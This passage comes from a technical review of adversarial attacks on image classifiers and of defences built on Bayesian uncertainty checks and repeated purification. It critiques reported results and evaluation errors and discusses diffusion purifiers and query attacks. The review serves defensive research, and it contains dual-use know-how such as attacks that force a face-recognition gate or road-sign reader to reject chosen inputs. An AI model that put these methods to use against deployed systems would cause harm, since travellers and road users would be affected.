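| | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| | Function-space | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

The FGSM scores look good partly because FGSM often failed to fool the network. With Bayes by Backprop on CIFAR-10, for example, the network still classified 37% of the FGSM images correctly. PGD reduced this to 5%, about the same as for an ordinary network.

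Under PGD, all the methods except Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did much worse than random rejection, even though PGD did not target the uncertainty. For Bayes by Backprop on CIFAR-10, the second stage of PGD+ made no difference, because the attack on accuracy had already lowered the uncertainty enough. A stricter threshold would not help here, because it would reject clean images before adversarial ones.

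Feng and colleagues conclude that every method failed, but in their experiments Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did 10 to 13 points better than chance on MNIST. Some of the failure may therefore come from poor approximations of the posterior. Better approximations would not help the purification loop much, since the MNIST result did not hold on Fashion-MNIST and the network had only about 100,000 weights.

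The difference between FGSM and PGD matters for the loop's reported detection rates because Theagarajan and Bhanu tested the check by itself only with IFGSM, which, as they write it, is close to plain FGSM. Their results may therefore come from the kind of attack that an uncertainty check handles best. However, they assume an attacker who cannot see the Bayesian network, and Feng and colleagues leave transfer attacks to future work.

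### Errors in earlier positive results

Feng and colleagues also examined the public code behind several papers that had reported favourable results. In Smith and Gal's code, they found three errors:

- The network's normalisation layers were still in training mode, so they used statistics from the whole batch of images being tested. Clean, noisy and adversarial images went through in separate batches, which could have helped the detector tell the groups apart.
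- The code cut pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 when the noisy images used a scale up to 255. This destroyed most of the noisy images and made them look alike, and the network was then very certain about them. Noisy images counted as non-adversarial in the test, so their low uncertainty made the detector look better than it was.
- The attack applied the softmax function twice. A Bayesian network already outputs probabilities, and putting 99% and 1% through softmax again turns them into about 73% and 27%. The attack therefore worked with a distorted version of the network's predictions.

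After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, the detector did no better than chance against the original attack and worse against stronger ones. Measuring disagreement between weight samples worked no better than measuring total uncertainty.

Feng and colleagues found similar problems in papers that claimed Bayesian networks were more accurate under attack. Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues had reported robust accuracy on MNIST of 97.0% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 93.8% for Bayes by Backprop. With a corrected PGD attack, these fell to 2.2% and 0.1%. The original attack had averaged the gradients from separate weight samples, and numerical problems had turned many of those gradients into zeros. Feng and colleagues recommend averaging the predictions and then computing the gradient of the loss on that average.

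In a third paper, Zhang and colleagues had computed each gradient from a single randomly chosen weight sample, although the defence used many. Each of these errors weakened the attack or made the detector look better. They are easy to miss because designers have little reason to suspect a test on which their defence scores well.

### Forcing the system to reject ordinary inputs

An attacker can also try to raise uncertainty, so that the system refuses a picture it would have classified correctly. According to Feng and colleagues, Galil and El-Yaniv demonstrated an attack of this kind in 2021 on ordinary networks and on networks with Monte Carlo dropout. It raised the uncertainty for correctly classified images and lowered it for incorrectly classified ones. The attacker had to know the correct class of each image, which is easy for someone who can see the picture.

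An attacker should usually need a smaller change to raise uncertainty than to cause a wrong answer. Suppose there are two classes, all the weight samples agree, and the system compares the predicted class's aleatoric entry with the loop's threshold of 0.0572 for faces. An image with a 99% probability of the correct class passes. To get it flagged, the attacker only has to lower that probability to just under 94%, but to cause a wrong answer, they have to lower it below 50%.

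Feng and colleagues tested a related failure. They gave a network trained on digits a mixture of digits and pictures of clothing, and altered only the clothing, to lower the network's uncertainty about it. For Bayes by Backprop, the average accuracy after rejection fell from 83.9% to 18.0%, because the detector now rejected the digits first. Altering the clothing causes digits to be rejected only in a system that rejects a fixed share of its inputs. The loop uses fixed thresholds, so the digits would still pass as before, and the clothing would pass too.

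To make the loop reject an ordinary image, the attacker has to alter it in a way that keeps the uncertainty high through every round of cleaning. The purifiers therefore give some protection. But even if they remove the change, the extra rounds take computation, so an attacker who sends many such images could slow the system down for everyone.

Anyone can get their own picture rejected by blurring it or covering the lens, but a subtle change to someone else's input is a more serious threat. A sticker on a road sign could make passing cars reject their images of it, and an attacker with access to a camera's image feed could make a face-recognition gate keep rejecting one particular person. In both cases, the rejections would look to the operator like the system's normal response to uncertain inputs.

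The attack causes queues if a human officer checks each rejected traveller, but if the system denies entry automatically, the attacker can decide who gets in. An operator could raise the thresholds in response to a wave of rejections, but this would also let more adversarial images through. The adaptive attack that Theagarajan and Bhanu define is designed to find a wrong class with low uncertainty, so testing against it does not measure the risk of forced rejections.

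### Training Bayesian networks to resist attack

The most reliable way to make an ordinary network robust is to train it on adversarial examples, and several researchers have tried this with Bayesian networks. Feng and colleagues review this work up to 2022. Liu and colleagues reported in 2018 that random weights made adversarial training more effective, but Zimmermann found in 2019 that much of the benefit disappeared when the attacker averaged gradients over the weight samples. Doan and colleagues observed in 2022 that adversarial training can make the weight samples collapse towards a single solution, and proposed a training objective to keep them apart.

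Such a collapse would especially harm an uncertainty check, because nearly identical weight samples will agree on almost every image, including adversarial ones. A network could then become more accurate under attack while its epistemic uncertainty became useless for detecting adversarial images.

Feng and colleagues also object that adversarial training replaces the data on which the Bayesian calculation is based, so the result no longer approximates the posterior for the original data. LiBRe suggests that a detector can work well without a faithful posterior, so this may not matter to a defender. Feng and colleagues' other criticism matters more in practice. The adversarially trained Bayesian networks they reviewed had been tested only for accuracy under attack, not for whether their uncertainty could still identify the images they got wrong.

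## What repeated cleaning does and when it stops helping

An attacker may be able to lower the uncertainty while the image is still misclassified, so passing the uncertainty check doesn't prove that the cleaning worked. Theagarajan and Bhanu also offer as evidence that the purifiers hardly change the image after a few rounds, which they take to mean that the purifiers have removed all they can.

### Choosing the number of rounds

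To choose M, the maximum number of rounds, Theagarajan and Bhanu attacked the student model with IFGSM, BIM and PGD at budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, then sent the attacked images through the purifiers six times. For each round they measured the L2 distance between the image that went in and the image that came out:

$$d_n = \|x_n - x_{n-1}\|_2$$

Here $x_n$ is the image after $n$ rounds, and the distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixels. On traffic signs (GTSRB) and Tiny-ImageNet, the distance changed little after three rounds, so they set M to 3. They set it to 4 for vehicles (MIO-TCD) and faces (MS-Celeb). They judged this from plots and give no numerical rule for deciding when the distance has levelled off. Both uncertainty values also fell from round to round and levelled off after about M rounds.

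They point out that M is higher for larger images. It is 3 for the two datasets with images 64 pixels wide and 4 for the two with images 128 and 224 pixels wide. Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and the use of L2 distance may partly explain the difference. L2 distance grows with the number of pixels, so the same average change per pixel gives a distance 3.5 times as large at 224 pixels wide as at 64.

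The image can also keep changing after the curve levels off. If $d_n$ settles at 2, the image still moves by 2 in every round, perhaps back and forth or steadily away from the original. Only a distance near zero would show that the image has stopped changing. The distance is unlikely to reach exactly zero, because ShieldNets draws its output at random.

The published curves show only distance and uncertainty. Accuracy after each round would have been a more direct guide, and the test images all had the labels needed to calculate it.

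### What Theorem 1 proves

The 2021 paper also gives a mathematical argument, Theorem 1, that purification has a limit. Take a clean image $X$ with true class $Y$, and let $\Delta$ be the set of all changes within the perturbation budget. The theorem assumes that the protected classifier's loss $L$ varies continuously with the image, and that the purifier's output always stays within the budget of the clean image. The purifier's average loss then cannot be lower than the loss at the best image in that neighbourhood, $X + \beta_0$, where

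$$\beta_0 = \arg\min_{\beta \in \Delta} L(X + \beta, Y; \theta)$$

A purifier that always outputs $X + \beta_0$ reaches the limit.

The theorem follows because a continuous function has a lowest value on a closed and bounded set, and an average of several values cannot be below the lowest of them. The theorem holds for every purifier that meets the assumptions, including one that returns its input unchanged, so it doesn't show how close a real purifier comes to the limit. It also doesn't involve rounds, so it doesn't show that cleaning an image again brings it any nearer to $X + \beta_0$.

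The ideal purifier would also need information that no real purifier has. Finding $\beta_0$ requires the clean image, the classifier's weights and the true class, and the true class is what the system is meant to predict.

Even the ideal output differs from the clean picture by a small change that raises the classifier's confidence in the right answer, much like an adversarial change in reverse. This is because the clean picture is only one of the candidates, and the best candidate has at most the same loss and usually less.

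The assumption about the purifier's output can fail too. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and an attack with a budget of 26 levels raises it to 126. If PixelDefend may move each pixel by 26 levels, it can set this one to any value from 100 to 152, and 152 is twice the budget away from the original. A second round could move the pixel even further from the original.

Theagarajan and Bhanu treat the flat curves as support for the theorem and conclude that the image has reached the limit after M rounds. But the curves show the distance between successive images, whereas the theorem is about the classifier's loss. An image can stop changing wherever the purifier returns roughly what it receives, whether the loss there is high or low.

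### Coming to rest in the wrong class

In this invented example, a single number describes each image. Ordinary images of class A lie near 0 and those of class B near 1. The classifier sets the boundary slightly too low and labels anything above 0.40 as B. Each round of cleaning moves an image halfway to the nearer group. Two clean images of class A have values 0.30 and 0.38, and an attacker adds 0.15 to each.

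| Round | First image | Distance moved | Second image | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0.450 | – | 0.530 | – |
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.765 | 0.235 |
| 2 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.883 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.941 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.971 | 0.029 |

The classifier gets both attacked images wrong. Cleaning repairs the first but turns the second into a typical picture of class B. The distances for the two images are almost the same in every round, so they don't show which one the purifier repaired. Uncertainty would not help either, because both images end up near a group of ordinary pictures, where a Bayesian network is normally confident. More cleaning makes the wrong answer for the second image look better supported.

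A defender could also stop cleaning each image once its $d_n$ falls below a small tolerance. This would save computation on images that settle quickly. In the loop it could also allow earlier rejection, since an image that has stopped changing and still fails the check will probably fail again after the next round. If the purifier's output is random, the tolerance would have to be larger than the random changes between rounds, or the cleaning would never stop. However, as a sign of safety, this rule has the same weakness as a fixed M. With a tolerance of 0.05, both images in the table stop after round 4.

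Some purifiers can also stop with the image between classes. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) discusses purifiers that follow the score, the direction in which the probability density of ordinary images rises fastest. Each step is proportional to the score, so the image stops changing wherever the score is zero. The score is zero at peaks of the density, but also at saddle points, where the density rises in some directions and falls in others. A learned score also contains errors, which can create zeros where the true density has neither a peak nor a saddle point.

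Their own purifier uses a different test. It adds random noise to a candidate image, asks a trained model to restore it, and measures how far the restored image is from the candidate. The average over many noise samples is the expected reconstruction error

$$R(x;\sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|x - \hat{x}(x + \sigma\xi)\|_2^2\right]$$

where $\xi$ is the noise, $\sigma$ its strength and $\hat{x}$ the restored image. Near a peak, the model tends to bring the disturbed image back to where it started, so the error is low. The purifier searches within a fixed distance of the input for an image with a low error. It also requires the error to stay low when the candidate shifts slightly, because minima caused by mistakes in the model tend to be narrow.

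Hoang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the result approaches a local peak as the noise shrinks. This deals with passes and false zeros, but it doesn't ensure the right class. The peak may belong to another class, as happened with the second image in the table.

### What one round does to images that need no cleaning

Theagarajan and Bhanu also tested whether cleaning damages images that do not need it. They attacked the test images with IFGSM at ε = 0.05, selected those that failed to fool the protected classifier, cleaned each once, and compared the classifier's labels before and after. On vehicles, 99.5% of the images kept their label (134 of 26,439 changed). Faces had the lowest share, which the paper gives as 97.4% (15 of 562 changed). On the other four datasets, the share was between 98.1% and 98.9%.

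This result is favourable, but the test was easy. The paper calls the images "non-adversarial", although all of them had been through the attack and were the ones whose predicted class it had failed to change. They were therefore probably further than most from the boundary between classes. On CIFAR-10 they made up only 2,617 of the 10,000 test images. Cleaning is most likely to push an untouched image into another class when the image is near a boundary, and the sample would have excluded most such images.

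The test also covers a single round, but the loop allows three or four. If each round changed the label of 2.7% of faces, independently of the rounds before, about 10% would have changed after four. The true figure may well be lower, because later rounds alter the image less, but Theagarajan and Bhanu do not report it. They compared the new labels with the classifier's earlier ones instead of the true classes, so a few of the changes may have been corrections.

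Unlike the loop, most later purifiers clean every input, so researchers have measured directly what they do to unaltered images.

### Cleaning by adding noise and removing it

Since 2022, most research on purification has used diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, each of which removes a little of the noise. To purify an image, the defender first adds noise to it and then runs the model's last steps to remove the noise again. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, write the noisy image as

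$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

where $x_0$ is the input, $\eta$ is random noise and $\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 towards 0 as the number of noising steps $t$ grows.

With their noise schedule, 100 steps give an $\alpha_t$ of about 0.90. The picture keeps 95% of its contrast, and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the scale from −1 to 1 that these models normally use, or 41 of the 255 levels in an image file. An adversarial change of 8 levels is small by comparison, so the noisy version of the attacked picture looks much like that of the clean one, and the model will tend to restore both to similar pictures.

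The noise also hides real detail, which the model has to fill in from what it has learned about other pictures. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much makes the model produce a different picture. Lee and Kim varied the amount on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy on clean images fell steadily as they added noise, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell beyond 200 steps.

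A single purification of this kind consists of many small cleaning steps, and a defender can run the whole process several times. Each full cycle of adding and removing noise corresponds to one round of the loop, but these systems run a fixed number of rounds with no check between them.

### More rounds for the defender, fewer for the attacker

Lee and Kim tested how the number of rounds affects diffusion purification against an attacker who knows the whole defence. On CIFAR-10, more rounds raised robust accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images. They give exact figures for ImageNet, with a budget of 4 levels.

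| Rounds in the defence | Rounds the attacker simulates | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 64.80% | 19.84% |
| 1 | 2 | 64.80% | 26.84% |
| 2 | 1 | 59.06% | 27.85% |
| 2 | 2 | 59.06% | 25.00% |

Each defence should be judged by its lowest robust accuracy, because an attacker can choose the simulation that works best. By that measure, a second round raised robust accuracy by 5.2 points, from 19.84% to 25.00%. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.7 points. If a system cleans every input, the second round would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 53% of the inputs were attacks. A system that cleans only suspicious images loses less accuracy on clean ones, though the loop's check also flags many of them.

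Computing a gradient through every step of the defence takes too much memory, so the attacker has to simulate the defence. Lee and Kim do this with a surrogate process, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes gradients through this shorter process and then tests the finished image on the real defence.

The simulation doesn't need as many rounds as the defence. On CIFAR-10, when the defence used one or two rounds, simulating the same number worked best. The best attack simulated two rounds against a three-round defence and three rounds against a five-round defence. Lee and Kim don't establish why, but they note that a shorter process reduces the randomness that builds up over many denoising steps. The gradient may therefore be more useful even though it describes the defence less exactly.

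An attacker can't know in advance how many rounds an image will go through, because that depends on the uncertainty check. This is a possible argument for the loop, but it is weaker if Lee and Kim's result carries over to the loop's purifiers, because the attacker could then prepare the image against one or two rounds without knowing the total.

Lee and Kim also designed a defence with eight rounds, which adds little noise in the first four and more in the last two. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, its robust accuracy was 55.82%, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure, a diffusion purifier with one round. Accuracy on clean images was about 90% for both. The extra rounds may not explain the whole gain, because the defence also combined the results of ten separate purification runs, which Lee and Kim found improves accuracy on clean images. The strongest attack they tried simulated only three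 of the eight rounds, though one that simulated four did nearly as well. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same size reached 66.01% robust accuracy without any purifier.

### How close the result should stay to the input

Cleaning does less damage to a picture if the result must stay close to the input. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, runs four rounds of cleaning and steers each one back towards the image it received. Lee and Kim tested two ways of measuring closeness and a version without steering.

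| Steering towards the input | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| By squared pixel difference | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| By structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Steering improved accuracy on clean images by up to 6 points, but it also preserved the adversarial change. With the stronger form of steering, four rounds of cleaning left almost no protection. Testing with BPDA, which replaces the purifier's gradient with an approximation, gave nearly the same robust accuracy for all three versions, so the test did not reveal the problem.

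The same conflict affects how Theagarajan and Bhanu measured success. A high share of unchanged labels and a small distance between input and output are good signs when the pictures are clean, but when the pictures have been attacked, the same results may mean that the purifier has left the attack in place.

In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) try to keep the result at a distance that is neither too small nor too large. They point out that the theory behind diffusion purification shows that the noisy versions of clean and attacked images become alike, but does not guarantee that the restored image belongs to the original class. They call a change of class "purification error" and illustrate it with data in two groups, centred at 1 and −1. A point from the group at 1 drifts too far when noise is added and returns as an ordinary member of the group at −1, which is the wrong class.

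The purifier adds much more noise than earlier ones. While removing the noise, it pulls the image towards a target that lies in a random direction from the input, at a distance between a minimum and a maximum. The pull weakens as the noise level falls and stops before the last steps so that they don't restore the attack.

There is also a proof that the result is likely to stay within the maximum distance if the pull is strong enough. The guarantee for the minimum distance is much weaker. It gives a probability of at least $1/(2\sqrt{2\pi}N)$ for $N$ steps, which is about 0.5% for 38 steps, though the real probability may be far higher. Neither guarantee concerns the class of the result.

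Nguyen and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet with a budget of 4 levels, about 2 points above the previous best. Their method purified an image in 1.08 seconds, while Lee and Kim's eight rounds took 46.98 seconds on the same type of processor. One run with more noise can therefore compete with many gentle rounds in a small fraction of the time.

The 44.23% is for AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that researchers developed mainly to test classifiers without purifiers. Lee and Kim had found it weaker against diffusion purifiers than PGD with EOT, which averages gradients over random runs. DiffPure, for example, kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. Nguyen and colleagues also used PGD with EOT, but their record is not for that attack.

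### Exact gradients through a long purifier

These robust accuracies depend on how well the attacker can compute gradients through many cleaning steps. By the chain rule, the gradient for the whole purifier is the product of the gradients of its steps. Standard software keeps every intermediate result in memory until it has computed this product, so memory use grows with the number of steps.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) uses gradient checkpointing to limit the memory an attacker needs to compute the gradient through every purification step. The attacker runs the purifier once and saves only the image and the random noise at each step. Working backwards from the last step, the attacker then recalculates each step from its saved image and noise, computes its gradient and discards the calculation. This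 gives the exact gradient and keeps processor memory constant however many steps there are, but the computation takes about twice as long. In the paper's test, the standard method ran out of memory beyond 150 steps.

They used this to test three purifiers on 510 CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 8 levels. DiffPure treats adding noise as a continuous process, while the other diffusion purifier treats it as separate steps. The energy-based purifier learns a function that has low values for ordinary images, and moves the input towards lower values in 1,500 small, partly random steps. Without purification, the classifier was right on 95.10% of the clean images.

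| Purifier | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Discrete diffusion | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

Against a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, the two diffusion purifiers scored 42.75% and 35.29%, and the energy-based purifier again scored 6.08%.

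The energy-based purifier takes the most cleaning steps in the table and has the lowest accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The three purifiers use different models, so the number of steps is not the only possible cause, but 1,500 steps did not make up for other weaknesses. Du and colleagues had to train a version with smoother internal functions because the original does not suit their method, and the 6.08% applies to that version. The original scored 54.9% in its own published test, which used BPDA.

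Most of the correction to DiffPure's robust accuracy came from a better approximation of the gradient, several years before the exact calculation. The DiffPure paper had reported about 70%, using a method that estimates the gradient with little memory. Lee and Kim's approximation lowered this to 46.84% in 2023, and the exact gradient lowered it only slightly further. The last two results come from different samples of images, so part of the gap between them may be chance.

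On 100 ImageNet images with a budget of 4 levels, DiffPure kept 22% accuracy with one classifier and 34% with a larger one. Its designers had reported 40.93% and 44.39%. With a sample of 100, each new figure is uncertain by 4 or 5 points, which is too little to explain the first difference and probably too little to explain the second.

Checkpointing would let an attacker compute exact gradients through the purification loop for smooth purifiers such as MagNet's autoencoder, but the attacker would still need an approximation for PixelDefend.

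### Random results and fixed ones

When a purifier is random, one run per image gives a noisy measurement of robust accuracy. Du and colleagues repeated an attack on DiffPure three times with the same 60 images. With one purification per image, robust accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3%. When they averaged the classifier's predictions over 50 purifications of each image, it ranged only from 55.0% to 58.3%.

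Averaging also recovers some of the accuracy lost to cleaning. On the 510 clean images, DiffPure with one purification lowered accuracy from 95.10% to 89.00%, and averaging over 50 purifications raised it to 93.33%. With a random purifier, some of the loss therefore comes from chance variation in a single run. The loop averages the outputs of different purifiers within each round, but it sends only one finished image to the protected classifier.

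Hoang and colleagues remove the randomness from their purifier by fixing its noise samples, so the same input always gives the same output. They argue that a random purifier may look strong only because the attacker cannot predict its random numbers. They cite Liu and colleagues as finding that random purifiers can lose most of their robust accuracy when the attacker knows these numbers. Hoang and colleagues accept that few real attackers would know them, but testing against one who does gives a lower bound on accuracy that doesn't depend on luck. They report large gains over earlier purifiers in such tests.

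A fixed purifier is easier to evaluate because the attacker doesn't have to average over random runs. But it lacks the protection against query attacks that Guo and colleagues found in random purifiers.

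## Results against attackers who cannot see the defence

In most of their tests of the whole loop, Theagarajan and Bhanu made the adversarial images on a substitute model, without using the purifiers or the uncertainty check, and then sent the images through the loop. The attacks transferred well to the classifier, even though its architecture differed from the substitute's. Without a defence, the classifier's accuracy on German traffic signs fell from 96.45% to between 22% and 29%, depending on the attack.

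The attacker's substitute is supposed to have the same architecture and training data as the defender's. The main tables report two settings for each of four datasets, and the defender has more of the classifier's training images in one than in the other. The substitute and the attack images should therefore differ between the settings. Yet the accuracy without a defence is identical to two decimal places in both settings, for every dataset and attack. Theagarajan and Bhanu may have measured it only once, or they may have used the same attack images in both settings. If they used the same images, the attacker did not benefit from the extra data as the defender did, which could account for some of the reported benefit of having more data.

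### Accuracy under transfer attacks

The table gives results for PGD in the setting where the defender has less data. For Tiny-ImageNet, a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the classifier's top five guesses, and the attacker had to push the true class out of the top five.

| Dataset | ε | Clean images, no defence | PGD, no defence | PGD, best single purifier | PGD, three purifiers |
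|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.1 | 96.45% | 24.51% | 86.42 ± 3.28% | 88.41 ± 3.28% |
| MIO-TCD (vehicles) | 0.05 | 94.68% | 15.89% | 81.25% | 82.48% |
| MIO-TCD (vehicles) | 0.1 | 94.68% | 12.76% | 75.07% | 75.78% |
| MS-Celeb (faces) | 0.05 | 90.32% | 22.03% | 64.05 ± 2.77% | 65.78 ± 2.91% |
| MS-Celeb (faces) | 0.1 | 90.32% | 17.94% | 62.58 ± 2.84% | 62.97 ± 2.71% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (top five) | 0.1 | 72.30% | 8.24% | 41.28% | 42.86% |

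With all three purifiers, the loop recovered 89% of the accuracy that the attack had removed on traffic signs, but only 62% to 64% on faces and 54% on Tiny-ImageNet. Part of the difference may come from the defender's training data, which for faces contained only pictures of other people. *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (2025) reports a similar dependence on training data in newer purifiers. NRP, trained on a general photograph collection, worked on ImageNet but not on the small images of CIFAR-10. DiffPure did poorly on CIFAR-100 when it used a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10.

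ShieldNets is the best single purifier in every row, and adding the other two raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 2.0 points. Across all attacks and settings for these four datasets, 27 comparisons between the ensemble and the best single purifier have error bars, which overlap in 26 cases. The exception is Tiny-ImageNet under IFGSM when the defender also had half of the classifier's training images, where the ensemble scored 50.34 ± 1.08% and ShieldNets 47.17 ± 1.06%. The ensemble's lead is consistent, but it is too small to confirm for most individual datasets and attacks.

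More importantly, Theagarajan and Bhanu also ran the single purifiers inside the loop, so they give no results for a purifier that cleans every image once, as its designers intended. The tables therefore can't show how much of the accuracy comes from repetition and checking, which are the method's main novelty.

The attack budget for Tiny-ImageNet is also in doubt. The main results report 12.76% accuracy without a defence at ε = 0.1. In the test of how cleaning affects images that don't need it, an IFGSM attack with ε = 0.05 failed on 1,276 of 10,000 images, which is the same accuracy. For vehicles and faces, the two sets of results agree at ε = 0.05. One of the two Tiny-ImageNet budgets is probably a mistake, so the attack in the main results may be half as large as stated.

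### Attacks too large to clean

In their 2020 paper, Theagarajan and Bhanu also tested faces at ε = 0.2. After cleaning, the classifier classified only about 42% of the images correctly, and both average uncertainties were well above their thresholds. They concluded that the system would reject all such images. This result is the strongest argument for the uncertainty check, because without it the purifier would have passed these images to a classifier that got most of them wrong.

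The conclusion is plausible, but an average above the threshold doesn't show that every image is above it. A count of the rejected images would have shown whether the conclusion is correct.

A system that rejects every image gives no answers to score, so the 42% must include correct answers that a real user would not have received, because the system would have refused to classify those images. The figure measures the purifiers and the classifier together, without rejection, and the main accuracy figures may well do the same.

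In the 2021 paper, Theagarajan and Bhanu argue that an attacker cannot succeed by raising the budget, because the uncertainty rises too. This holds for very large changes, but uncertainty rose slowly at smaller budgets. When they raised the IFGSM budget on vehicles from 0.05 to 0.1, the share of wrong answers rose from 14.2% to 23.0%. The average aleatoric uncertainty rose only from 0.0527 to 0.0547, still below the threshold of 0.0604, and the epistemic average also stayed below its threshold. An attacker would do best with a budget large enough to cause many errors but small enough for most images to pass the uncertainty check.

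### Accepted but wrong

A wrong answer does the most harm when the system accepts the image, because the user gets no warning. Neither paper reports how often the system accepted an image and answered wrongly, but the published averages allow an estimate.

Let $A$ be the accuracy after cleaning and $a$ the share of images that the system accepts. A share $1-A$ of the images is wrong, and rejection can remove at most $1-a$ of them. The share that is both accepted and wrong is therefore at least

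$$(1-A) - (1-a) = a - A$$

This holds whether the reported accuracy covers all images, covers only the accepted ones, or counts rejections as errors.

In the 2020 paper, accuracy on faces under FGSM at ε = 0.05 was 69.84%, compared with about 90% on clean faces. After purification, the two average uncertainties were about 2.9 and 3.4 standard deviations below their thresholds. If the reported spread describes differences between images, and the values follow a bell curve, the system would reject only about 0.2% of the faces. It would then accept and misclassify about 30% of all the attacked faces.

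For any distribution with this average and spread, bell curve or not, Cantelli's inequality limits the share of images above the two thresholds to 10.6% and 8.0%. Even if no image exceeded both thresholds and the classifier would have got every rejected image wrong, at least 11.6% of the attacked faces would be accepted and misclassified.

The 2021 paper has a similar result. Under IFGSM at the same budget, accuracy was 70.38%, and the averages were 2.2 and 2.3 standard deviations below the thresholds. If the values follow a bell curve, the system would reject at most 2.6% of the faces and give wrong answers for at least 27%, or about 590 of the 2,177 test images. The classifier would have got about 210 wrong without an attack, so the attack or the cleaning caused most of these errors. This estimate depends on the bell curve, because under Cantelli's inequality alone, the system could reject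 up to a third of the faces. The earlier paper protected a VGG classifier and the later one a ResNet, so the problem does not seem specific to one architecture.

Both estimates assume that the spread is between images. If it came from repeating the experiment, it would not measure variation between individual images, and the calculation would be invalid. The 2021 results support the assumption. For vehicles and Tiny-ImageNet, in the setting without shared training data, the accuracies have no spread, presumably because they come from a single run. The uncertainties from the same runs do have a spread, about as large as in the other experiments.

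For vehicles, the averages leave much more uncertainty about how accurate the accepted answers were. At ε = 0.1 under IFGSM, the classifier was wrong on 23% of the cleaned images, and the same bell-curve calculation gives a rejection rate between 24% and 39%. Accuracy on the accepted images could be as low as 62% if none of the wrong ones were rejected, or 100% if all of them were. The published results fit both cases, so an operator couldn't tell from them whether to trust the system or remove it.

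The rejection rate and the accuracy on accepted images would have distinguished them. Both are needed, because a system can get high accuracy on accepted images by rejecting nearly everything, or a low rejection rate by letting attacks through. The defender also needs both numbers for clean images, since a system that rejects many clean images is little use to ordinary users.

Carlini and Wagner had already recommended in 2017 that papers on detection report the share of attacks caught when the detector flags 1% of clean images. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) calls for a single error rate that takes rejection into account. Under this measure, the system fails if it accepts and misclassifies an attacked image, or if it rejects an unaltered one. Theagarajan and Bhanu had the labels and uncertainty values to compute all of these measures.

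### Query attacks on the unprotected classifier

Theagarajan and Bhanu also tested six query attacks, which need no substitute model. NES and SPSA estimate the gradient from the classifier's answers, and ZOO does so one coordinate at a time. SimBA tries random directions and checks whether each one brings the image closer to a wrong answer. NAttack learns a distribution of changes likely to fool the classifier, and the Boundary attack needs only the top class. The attacker had 1,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 0.1. Each entry gives accuracy without the defence, then with it.

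| Attack | Traffic signs | Faces | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 22.73% → 83.07% | 17.06% → 62.91% | 20.47% → 64.80% |
| NES | 27.02% → 80.18% | 16.54% → 60.29% | 24.58% → 66.19% |
| NAttack | 16.84% → 74.60% | 11.35% → 55.72% | 15.57% → 58.25% |
| SPSA | 23.79% → 85.04% | 19.18% → 59.67% | 21.27% → 61.06% |
| Boundary | 17.47% → 78.92% | 15.11% → 58.09% | 18.71% → 56.73% |
| ZOO | 25.40% → 80.39% | 18.58% → 63.90% | 23.89% → 64.33% |

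With the defence, accuracy ranged from 55.72% to 85.04%. Average accuracy was about 8 points lower on traffic signs, and 3 or 4 points lower on faces, than for images made on a substitute classifier with the same budget. Lower accuracy is expected because these attacks were prepared on the real classifier. For SimBA, Theagarajan and Bhanu also supplied the classifier's probabilities, which the attacker could not see under their own assumptions.

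But the attacker sent all the queries to the classifier without its defence, and only the finished images went through the loop. These are also transfer attacks, with the classifier itself in place of a substitute. In a deployed system, every query would go through the loop, so the answers would reflect cleaning and rejection. The attacker would then search for images that survive both, even without knowing that either exists.

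Query attacks have had very different results against other purifiers. The deterministic purifier that Guo and colleagues tested gave almost no protection against the Square attack. *ADBM* (2024) introduces a newer diffusion purifier and reports that attacks including Square and RayS, with 5,000 search steps each, hardly lowered accuracy with the purifier in place, although they worked very well on the classifier alone. Theagarajan and Bhanu report no query attack on the defended system, so their loop could resemble either purifier.

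### What an unaware attacker can still learn

An attacker who can't see the defence can still train a substitute for the defended system. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) distinguish two such attacks. In a pure black-box attack, the attacker trains the substitute on the original labels and never queries the system. In an adaptive attack, the attacker relabels the training images by querying the defended system, so the substitute learns to imitate the classifier and the defence together. Mahmood et al. tested both attacks on nine defences published from 2018 onwards, including several that alter the input before classification. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

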